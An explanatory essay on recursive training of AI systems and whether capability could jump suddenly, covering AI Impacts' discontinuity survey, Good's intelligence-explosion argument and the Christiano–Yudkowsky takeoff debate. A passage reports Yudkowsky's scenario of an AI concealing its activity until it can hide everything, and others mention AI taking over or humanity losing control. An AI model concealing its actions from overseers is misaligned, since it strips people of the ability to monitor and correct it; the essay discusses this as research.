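# Recursive training and sudden jumps in AI capability

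## Learners, outer loops and what a successor inherits

Recursive training means building artificial intelligence (AI) systems in sequence, each using something from an earlier one. AI companies already do this by copying a trained model and training the copy further, by teaching one model with text that another wrote, and by having models write part of the software used to make the next model. Since the 1960s, some researchers have expected a runaway sequence in which each machine designs a better one until machines far surpass people. Others expect the gains to shrink with each round, or to produce faster progress without a sudden jump.

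It matters who is right. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns that larger jumps in capability between successive model releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harms of moderately capable systems. Reaching the same capability over several years would leave some time for that.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training starts with weights that are more or less random. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next example. For a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the examples are stretches of text and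 the right answer is the word fragment that comes next. Training runs through trillions of these fragments. The arithmetic this requires is called training compute, and it accounts for a large part of the cost of a leading model.

A learner is any system that changes its behaviour through experience or data. Its inner loop is the repeated correction by which it learns. This loop depends on choices made before it starts, such as the network's architecture (how many weights it has and how they connect), the size of each correction and which examples to use. An outer loop is a process that tries different choices and keeps the ones that produce good learners.

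Suppose an engineer wants to train a network to read handwritten digits, but does not know how large the corrections during training should be. Engineers call this size the learning rate. A short program trains four networks on the same 10,000 images, changing only the learning rate, which it sets to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. It then tests them on 1,000 new images, and they get 80, 95, 90 and 10 per cent right, respectively. (Guessing would get about 10 per cent.) The program keeps the value 0.01, deletes all four networks, and trains four new ones at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04.

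Ten rounds of this take forty complete training runs, and only one number is kept. Anyone who later trains a digit reader can reuse that number. But the outer loop learns very little per unit of compute, only one test score for each full run of the inner loop. Engineers call this kind of search meta-optimisation, or architecture search when it varies the network's structure.

The outer loop can consist of people instead of a program, as it has for most of the field's history. They tried an idea, looked at the score, and told their colleagues if it worked.

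### Four kinds of inheritance

A generation is one full pass in which a learner, or something it produced, is used to build its successor. In the digit example, the successor inherits only a learning rate, but real successors can inherit much more, and through quite different mechanisms.

The most direct thing a successor can inherit is its predecessor's weights. When OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it started with the weights of its earlier model GPT-3 and trained them further on human demonstrations and preferences. Ray Solomonoff anticipated the savings in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He wrote that training one very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next would cost very little, because the contents of memory can move rapidly from one machine to another. However, weights fit only the architecture they came from, or a close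 relative of it.

Outputs pass to successors more freely, because a successor of any design can learn from text that a predecessor wrote. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a method called STaR in its survey of self-improving systems. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a filter selects the useful attempts, and further training uses those attempts. The inheritance is often less deliberate. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites a report by GitHub, a large host of software code, of 7.38 billion commits (saved changes) in September 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier. People increasingly produce that code together with coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps, and developers train general-purpose models on a selection of it.

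A successor can also inherit a learning method or an architecture while everything else starts afresh. A familiar example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Almost every large language model since has used some version of it, though each new model's weights had to be learned through training. People invented the transformer, but machines have found methods too. Ord points to work from 2016 in which researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms, the rules that turn errors into corrections of the weights. The successor still has to be trained, but a better method makes that training, and all later training of the same kind, more effective.

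Finally, the predecessor can do some of the research, such as writing code, preparing training tasks or running experiments, and engineers use the results. None of its weights or text needs to end up in the successor. Sunehag describes current leading models as speeding up work on their successors by helping people produce code and training tasks faster, while human direction, testing and review help determine which results are kept. Most of the argument about runaway progress concerns this kind of inheritance, since a model that is good enough at research could improve all the other kinds.

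A leading model in 2026 probably inherits in all four ways, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its advantage over its predecessor. A limit on one, such as a shortage of good training text, does not necessarily apply to the others.

### Improving the system, and improving what improves it

In the digit example the networks got better from round to round, but the search program did not. Its tenth round was exactly as clever as its first. Liu and colleagues put the distinction into a formula:

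Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing being improved, at version k, Φ is the feedback on how well it works, and I is the Improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. For the digit reader, X is the learning rate, Φ the test scores and I the search program. In a large AI laboratory, the Improver includes researchers, code, chips and, increasingly, models. The recursion deepens only if I gets better as well as X. A language model that writes machine-learning code can contribute to I, which a digit-reading network cannot do, and this is why an old thought experiment has become a practical question.

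Liu and colleagues caution against assuming that the two kinds of improvement go together, even though a better programmer might be expected to be better at programming AI. A system can keep producing better agents by a fixed update strategy, and those gains alone do not show that it has become better at generating further gains. Solomonoff's essay contains an early example. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had done well in several problem areas, but Lenat had not got it to devise good heuristics (rules of thumb) for itself.

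Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, proposes to judge whether an Improver has got better by how much work improvements take. A system makes a positive "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. Suppose a laboratory needed 1,000 units of work for the last improvement. The Improver has got better if the next comparable improvement takes 800 units with the new model, but not if it takes 1,200. Progress may speed up even in the second case. If the laboratory could do 1,000 units a month before and can now do 3,000, the next improvement will take twelve days, while the last one took thirty. Sunehag thinks something like this can happen in practice, because more machines, more contributors and better sharing of results can outweigh an increase in the work each improvement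 needs. Faster progress is therefore weak evidence that the recursion is deepening.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction in different terms. They call self-improvement "weak" when a system optimises its performance within a fixed framework, as in architecture search, and "strong" when it improves its own capability to improve. They judge virtually all current self-improving models and agents to be weak, and find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. Their assessment covers only systems that modify themselves, so it leaves open how to classify a laboratory in which people and models build the next model together. Most of the recursion now takes place in such laboratories.

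### Good's argument and its descendants

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea at least twice, including in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would follow at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger and much more economical one. Good considered that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He guessed 1978 as the date.

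The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess at the principles of later ones because machines would design them. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes the argument and includes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

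Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". His definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that the second machine would improve on the first by as much as the first improved on us, or that the improvement would take no longer. As Ord notes, the repetition (one system creates a second, which creates a third) is only implicit in Good's text. The philosopher David Chalmers later proposed a premise that would help support the argument, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. That is a substantive claim and may be false. Good also compared his machine with single human beings, whereas large communities of people design computers.

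Solomonoff's milestones included a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement, then one with roughly a human's ability to solve problems in chosen fields, and then machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community, which he put at several thousand creative people at most. In his account, machine researchers double the pace of hardware progress only at that stage, and he added a short calculation in which the growth that follows has no upper limit.

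Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the process its lasting name, recursive self-improvement. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) placed the start of the loop at a much earlier stage of AI development than Good had. He wrote that any degree of intelligence in an AI, however primitive, becomes a tool for building more. But in the version published in 2007, he reserved the term "true recursive self-improvement" for a later stage, after the AI had achieved general intelligence and a significant understanding of its own design.

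Usage has since diverged. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) compares definitions from 28 publications and finds that most of the terms were never taken up again after they were coined. Authors who use the same word can still mean very different things by it. One economist uses "singularity" for the moment when economic growth crosses 20 per cent a year, while three others use it for growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

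A laboratory in which models write most of the code and people still choose the experiments is engaged in recursive self-improvement on Ord's definition, since he applies the term wherever AI helps to build better AI, whether humans do almost all of the work or none. It does not qualify under the definition that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic gave in June 2026, which requires a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Cunningham records that Clark separately called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. The laboratory in this example might well meet the prosaic standard. Sunehag's standard is stricter in a different way, since he would ask whether comparable improvements now take less work and whether that continues from one successor to the next.

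Ord's broad sense covers sequences that explode, sequences that only multiply the speed of progress, and sequences that fizzle out. It is the most useful sense for asking whether progress would jump, because using it doesn't presuppose an answer.

### A jump, a change of rate, and acceleration that sustains itself

People who predict an "intelligence explosion" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Suppose a measure of AI capability has risen by 10 points a year for a decade.

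A sudden jump would be a rise of 40 points in a single month. Its size is the time the same rise would have taken at the earlier rate of 10 points a year, here about four years. Afterwards the measure might return to that rate. A single lucky discovery could cause such a jump without any recursion.

In a change of rate, the measure starts rising by 20 points a year and keeps rising at that rate. No single month stands out, but after ten years capability is 100 points above the old trend. AI might have this effect if it doubled researchers' productivity once. In 1962, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, and a very large change of rate would strictly be enough to meet that definition.

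The strongest claim is that acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that each generation of AI makes the next one easier to improve, so the measure rises faster each year even if the number of people and chips stays the same. For example, it might rise by 10 points one year, 20 the next and 40 the year after. This is hard to test because AI companies have been adding people and chips for years, which could explain any acceleration.

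## What counts as a sudden jump

A jump is a departure from what people had reason to expect, so defining one requires a rule for extrapolating from the past. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, developed such a rule and applied it to dozens of cases. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

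### Years of past progress

Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

Because the calculation subtracts the time that really passed, it ignores some abrupt events. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the case of a century without progress, after which all the progress expected in that century arrives at once. This does not count. Neither does the first appearance of something. The number of scooters of a new model goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which would be infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress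 around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

Suppose an AI score has risen by 12 points a year, with each quarterly release adding 3 points. If the rate doubles, each release adds 6 points. The first of these lands 3 points above the old trend, a quarter of a year's progress at the old rate, and few people would notice. But the score now rises 24 points in a year, a gain that used to take two years. A single release would have to add 123 points, 41 times the original 3-point step, to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

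The result would be different if somebody checked the score only every ten years. The first reading after the change would show a gain of 240 points where the trend predicted 120, which would count as a ten-year discontinuity under AI Impacts' method. Sparse records can make a change of rate look like a jump, and many historical records are sparse.

A ten-year threshold is also high for AI. It suits the height of buildings, where the record goes back millennia. Under this threshold, four years' worth of AI progress in one month would not count as a sudden jump, even though hardly anyone would call it gradual.

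### What the historical survey found

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs, and offered rewards ($50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover magazine). They found usable data for 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Together they had 88 such discontinuities, 39 of which were large.

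Many came from records so patchy that no forecast would have deserved much confidence. A researcher therefore judged whether each one broke clearly with an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust". Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
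- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Over about a thousand years before them, explosives went from half as strong as TNT to twice as strong, per kilogram. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

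On average, a trend had one large robust discontinuity per thousand years, which would give a particular trend about a 1 per cent chance of one in any decade. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Large robust discontinuities also accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. That share is not negligible, and it is probably a better guide to AI than the yearly rate if AI covers in ten years the kind of distance that other technologies covered in centuries. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

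The survey also gives some reason to expect AI progress to be smoother than average. Sixteen of the trends concerned a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Perhaps jumps are more likely where few people are trying to improve the feature being measured. Grace suspects that the Paris Gun, which fired 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building. AI companies, by contrast, work hard to improve overall capability. The survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, contained no discontinuity of ten years, but that is a small sample, and the image recognition trend had only two years of earlier results.

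Of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a warning of faster progress to come.

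### The choice of scale

Whether progress looks abrupt also depends on the units. Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which, as Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) explains, come from the results of games, with a higher rating for players who are more likely to win. On the usual formula, a lead of d points gives odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, if we ignore draws. Imagine a program that gains 50 points a year and keeps playing an opponent who never improves:

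| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's Elo rating rises in a straight line and its odds grow exponentially, but the games it wins increase by almost nothing after year 8. An analyst who drew a straight line through only the first two odds would expect a rise of about 1.1 a year. At that rate, reaching the third reading from the second would take 80 years. It took eight, so the analyst would find a discontinuity of 72 years. Someone who expected the odds to grow exponentially would find no discontinuity.

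AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* compares programs' Elo ratings with a linear trend, and finds no jump equal to ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. It was partly an artefact, because the Swedish association that tests the programs had moved some of them to faster computers just as a strong new program took the lead. The average program on the association's list gained 120 points.

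### Doublings of world output

In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require a capability score. By this test, progress is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, they will have slightly worse AI, which would also speed up growth enormously.

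Christiano called this outcome "slow takeoff", but growth would still be much faster than it is now. World output takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The test counts a change as sudden only if growth leaps from something like today's rate straight to an extreme one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same ratio to estimates of past output. The Industrial Revolution counts as gradual, but two earlier changes appear to be sudden. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other case, around the beginning of agriculture, rests on very thin records.

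However, economic output may be a poor measure of AI capability. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that growth lags behind new capabilities, and that rival powers might hoard their best systems, which would then add little to output. Humanity could therefore lose control of its future before output growth changed. Kokotajlo points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output only really picked up around 1850. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky likewise expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a sudden catastrophe, partly because regulation would keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy.

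*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the test can also classify steady growth as a sudden jump. Suppose AI produces 1 unit of output a year and everything else produces 99. If AI's output quadruples every year and the rest stays constant, total output in successive years is 100, 103, 115, 163 and 355. Output more than doubles in the last year, and it had not doubled over any earlier four-year period, so the test counts this as a sudden jump even though AI's output grew by the same factor every year.

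Other researchers measure how long the transition takes. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to human-level AI. A takeoff can be fast by either measure without departing from trend, if the trend is steep enough. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, though she considers it less likely.

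### Smooth capability, abrupt effects

In 1903 the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner six years later. It would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes improved in both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. In 1919 the winning aircraft averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record jumped in one day even though aeroplane speeds had risen gradually for years.

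Use of AI can also jump suddenly when it becomes reliable enough. Suppose a program carries out a task of 100 steps and cannot recover from a mistake. If it errs on 2 per cent of steps, it completes 13 per cent of its attempts. At 1 per cent it completes 37 per cent, and at half a per cent, 61 per cent. A firm that has to check every attempt and redo the failures might find the program useless until it succeeds at least half the time. That firm would start using the program for all tasks of this kind when the error rate fell from 1 per cent to half a per cent, although the earlier halving had not changed its decision.

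Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its second version was the first one good enough to begin replacing other ways of determining those shapes. He thinks the most important threshold may be strategic, because an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait to act until it can hide everything. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast gradual change in AI's effects too, including the jobs it does and the money people pay for it, and invited Yudkowsky to propose another measure.

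Christiano's expectation is reasonable for the economy as a whole. AI will cross thousands of firms' thresholds at different times, so total use should rise more smoothly than any one firm's use. This averaging does not smooth out the effect of a single threshold that matters more than all the others together, as one would in Yudkowsky's example of concealment.

An observer who knows where a threshold lies can sometimes predict the jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already travelling at thousands of miles an hour when its engines stop. Grace argues that anyone who followed rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted the leap in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. With AI, the trend is often clearer than the threshold. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human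 AI?* objects to forecasts from straight lines on graphs because, although the line may well continue, nobody knows what height on it corresponds to the outcomes people care about.

### Secret models, saturated tests and very fast climbs

Suppose the quarterly score tracks the best public result, and one laboratory stops publishing for a year while it doubles its own rate of progress. Its rivals keep raising the public record by 12 points a year. When the laboratory finally releases a model, it is 24 points better than its last one, and the public sees a jump to a year ahead of trend. The laboratory's staff saw four steps of 6 points, each no more than a quarter of a year early. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone claiming a jump has to specify whose record they mean. AI Impacts uses the best result known at each date, which would put the jump on the day of release.

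If the laboratory had no rivals and had kept improving at its old rate, the public would get a 12-point gain all at once after a year without a release. This would not be a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, but users would have to adapt to four releases' worth of change in a day.

A benchmark can hide a jump when scores are close to its maximum. If the best model scores 94 out of 100, even a vastly better successor can gain only 6 points, which is half a year's progress if scores had been rising by 12 points a year. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale helps for a while, since a rise in accuracy from 99.0 to 99.9 per cent is a tenfold fall in errors. AI Impacts checked the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse for AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. It found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate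 on any of these measures. Once a model makes no errors, measuring further progress requires a harder test, and a new test has no earlier trend to compare with.

The hardest case is a climb that is continuous but extremely fast. If capability, on some scale, doubles in a year and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the first ten doublings take about four and a half years. The next ten take less than six months, although they would have taken a decade at the original pace. Yet each doubling is less than two and a half months shorter than the one before.

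Whether a change counts as a sudden jump depends on which curve the observer was extrapolating. The ship Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ship sizes were expected to grow exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. If world output followed the same kind of curve from today's rate, with each doubling taking less time than the last, its growth would count as gradual under Christiano's test. AI Impacts accepts that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, but adds that a fast enough loop would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it. For example, a regulator who needed six months to write a rule could start when capability was a thousand times its original level and finish when it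 was a million times that level.

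## The argument from human evolution

Nobody has built a general intelligence before, but natural selection produced one, so people who expect a jump in AI capability often start from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago. Today a few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in the wild much as their ancestors did, while humans number eight billion and have travelled to the Moon.

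The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection was an outer loop. It altered animals' brains over many generations, and each brain then learned for itself during one lifetime.
2. In the human line, capability rose abruptly after fairly small changes to the brain.
3. The cause was general. An outer loop that keeps finding better learners will sooner or later find one whose abilities reach far beyond anything the loop rewarded.
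4. AI training shares this feature.

If all four are true, AI capability should also rise abruptly at some point, perhaps with little sign of it in the systems that came just before. This could happen even if AI did no AI research.

The search for a learning rate in the digit-reading example has the same structure as natural selection. The learning rate corresponds to the genes, a training run to a life, and the test score to the number of surviving offspring. After each test, the program deleted the networks and kept only a number, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

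### Yudkowsky's and Soares's versions

Yudkowsky has drawn two different conclusions from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much improvement a given amount of selection produced. Hominid brains grew about fourfold in five million years, and he sees no sign that each further improvement took ten times as long as the one before. He also considers the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking had been worth little, brains would have shrunk after such mutations. Because they grew instead, he infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

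Yudkowsky's argument is about returns on effort. He reasons that if steady pressure from outside produced steady gains, a mind that improved itself would improve faster and faster. This acceleration need not involve a sudden jump, but it does depend on AI doing the improving.

Yudkowsky makes his case for a jump in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of humans' environmental impact. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so he argues that modest additions to an ape must be enough to open up a huge range of new domains. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans were good enough for building nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to the design of a mind can produce a large gain in capability.

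Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the idea its best-known name, the "sharp left turn", in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he expects some team to build an AI that generalises so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI probably wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares adds that the AI's good behaviour would not generalise as its capabilities do. This second claim concerns the AI's goals, and the claim about capability could be true without it.

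Soares cites measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, on which humans with machines suddenly outstripped every other animal. He explains this by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that learns enough of them becomes generally competent, whatever its trainers intended. He says he does not mean recursive self-improvement, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

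Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity about what corresponds to what. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prefers a different comparison in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), where the genome corresponds to the program code that trains a network:

| In human history | In Yudkowsky's and Soares's comparison | In Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training, which adjusts the weights | Researchers and search programs choosing settings |
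| Learning within a lifetime | What a trained model works out in use | Training |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to human evolution, and in their comparison the jump in capability comes when a trained model can extend its own knowledge far beyond its training. Whether networks acquire their own learning procedure during training is an empirical question. Byrnes draws the comparison differently, and argues that a jump like the one in human evolution would require a search over learning algorithms that happened on a much better one.

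### How abrupt the human rise was

The oldest known stone tools are at least 2.5 million years old, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing began between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, and people first flew in 1783.

The archaeologist Ran Barkai, quoted in SciTechDaily, says that the human brain tripled in volume while the chimpanzee's stayed the same for seven million years. But he also says that human brains reached their maximum size about 300,000 years ago and shrank after people took up farming. So the sharp bends in Soares's curves for airspeed and altitude came almost 300,000 years after our brains had stopped growing. Our species had no farms for 96 per cent of its existence. Genes that affect the brain may have kept changing, but they can hardly explain the difference in technology between 1750 and 1969. The Moon landing required human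 brains, but it also required something else that had to build up first.

That something was culture, meaning the knowledge and skills that people learn from one another. Harvard Magazine (2023) reports that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich believes genetic and cultural evolution have been entwined for more than a million years. He thinks natural selection specifically favoured the capacity for culture, which did not "just pop up as a byproduct of intelligence". He rejects an older view that humans stopped evolving about 50,000 years ago, when a sudden and purely cultural kind of evolution took over. If Henrich is right, the changes to the brain were not especially small, because selection had more than a million years, or over 50,000 generations of twenty years each, to produce them.

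It is also less than 0.2 per cent of the time that animals have had brains. The premise of an abrupt rise therefore holds only if "abrupt" means very fast on the timescale of natural selection.

How quickly such a climb would happen in AI depends on what corresponds to a generation. If it is a three-month training run, 50,000 consecutive generations would take 12,500 years. If it is a single adjustment of a network's weights, 50,000 could fit into part of one training run, and the developers might not notice the climb until it was over.

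### What natural selection favoured

In *Takeoff speeds*, the essay that proposed the test based on doublings of world output, Christiano (2018) objects that chimpanzees are a misleading baseline. He argues that natural selection was not primarily favouring chimpanzees that could make tools, do science or accumulate culture, so it would be no surprise if some simple change made them much better at these things. Similarly, a bicycle maker who has worked on comfort for fifty years and ignored weight could probably halve the weight in the first year of trying.

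Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection might have produced little improvement in cultural abilities for so long. Selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a skill for its usefulness to distant descendants. Shared knowledge also mostly benefits the group, while selection acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching others. Once circumstances changed and these abilities became advantageous, they could improve quickly. The change may still have been continuous throughout when measured by reproductive success, which is what selection optimises.

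AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. If generality makes a system much more useful, they will build it in as early as they can, even if the early version is crude and makes the system slower or more expensive. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would then already be quite useful, and usefulness would rise fairly steadily. This is part of Christiano's case for continuous progress.

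Yudkowsky replies that natural selection wasn't favouring nuclear engineering in humans either, yet a modest number of genes opened up a great many domains at once. He concludes that changes with that effect exist, whatever selection was favouring when they arose. He calls it an argument from ignorance to say, as he thinks Christiano does, that we can go back to expecting smooth progress because conditions will be different this time. He concedes that the growth of generality should look "at least somewhat different" if developers aim for it. He finds it very plausible that AI will become general at an earlier and weaker stage than our ancestors did, but doubts that this would leave years between the first general systems and dangerous ones.

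Both sides accept that a small change can greatly improve an ability nobody has been trying to improve. They disagree about whether many such changes will be left after developers have spent years working on that ability.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* offers another defense of the evolutionary argument. Natural selection and the usual methods of training networks both proceed by small steps, each in a direction that brings improvement. The essay argues that if small steps produced a rapid rise, the landscape of possible minds must contain cliffs, and a method that looks for the steepest way up is more likely to meet them than a random walk. But 50,000 generations of small steps are evidence of a long, steep slope. A cliff would produce a large gain within a few generations, which the human record doesn't show. The essay is more convincing when it doubts that developers select for intelligence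 directly, since they use substitutes such as scores on narrow tasks.

If Christiano is right, human evolution gives little reason to expect a sudden jump in whatever developers are working to improve. They could still be surprised by abilities they do not measure or reward.

### Changes that developers might miss

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance, splits Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes neglected by natural selection would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gives this a 50 per cent chance of being true. The second, to which he gives 30 per cent, is that AI developers will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their systems. If the argument needs both claims and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of being right. Ngo treats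 these figures as very rough, and says that writing the essay moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Ngo considers three possible explanations for why other animals have so little culture:

- Culture may not be much use to animals without nearly human abilities in other respects (40 per cent).
- It may be useful to them, but selection does not directly favour it (45 per cent).
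- It may be too complex for them to acquire (15 per cent).

Only the explanation from selection supports Christiano's argument. If culture is of little use until other abilities are in place, its value could rise abruptly even under constant selection for it. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and one failure ends the chain, the chain lasts 1/(1 − *p*) learners on average. That is 10 learners at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. Suppose one learner in fifteen improves the skill. At 90 per cent accuracy, the skill usually dies out before anyone improves it, but at 95 per cent improvements can begin to accumulate. A small gain in copying accuracy therefore has a large effect, without any change in what is being selected for.

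However, some skills are harder to copy than others. An ape that can reliably copy nut-cracking may still fail to copy shelter-building. As general copying ability improves, skills should cross the threshold one after another, so the total would rise more smoothly than in this calculation.

Language is even harder to select for, because it is no use to a speaker without a listener. Listeners also need some protection from lies, and honest speakers need something in return. Ngo notes that many kinds of altruism have overcome similar problems by starting among relatives, and that Laland thinks language began this way. If culture would have been very useful to apes, it is odd that it never started among relatives too. Ngo nevertheless finds it plausible that chimpanzees could acquire useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

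Ngo's doubts about developers are more damaging to Christiano's argument. After *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, the field of AI dismissed neural networks, which it now depends on. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it would bring chimpanzees huge gains.

An oversight could hold back capability more in AI than elsewhere because computing power keeps growing while the oversight goes unnoticed. Suppose the usual method gains one point for every tenfold increase in compute, an overlooked method gains three, and the two are equal at some starting level. A team that switches to the better method after one tenfold increase would jump two points, while a team that switches after five increases would jump ten. This assumes that good ideas and compute reinforce each other. If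 they are substitutes, growing compute would make progress between discoveries smoother. Ngo guesses that they used to be substitutes and now reinforce each other, because researchers mostly look for ideas that make use of more compute.

Developers may also fail to select for what they want. Ngo thinks they might well build general AI by training on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure and hoping that the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. General ability would then be a by-product of selection for something else, as it was in human evolution.

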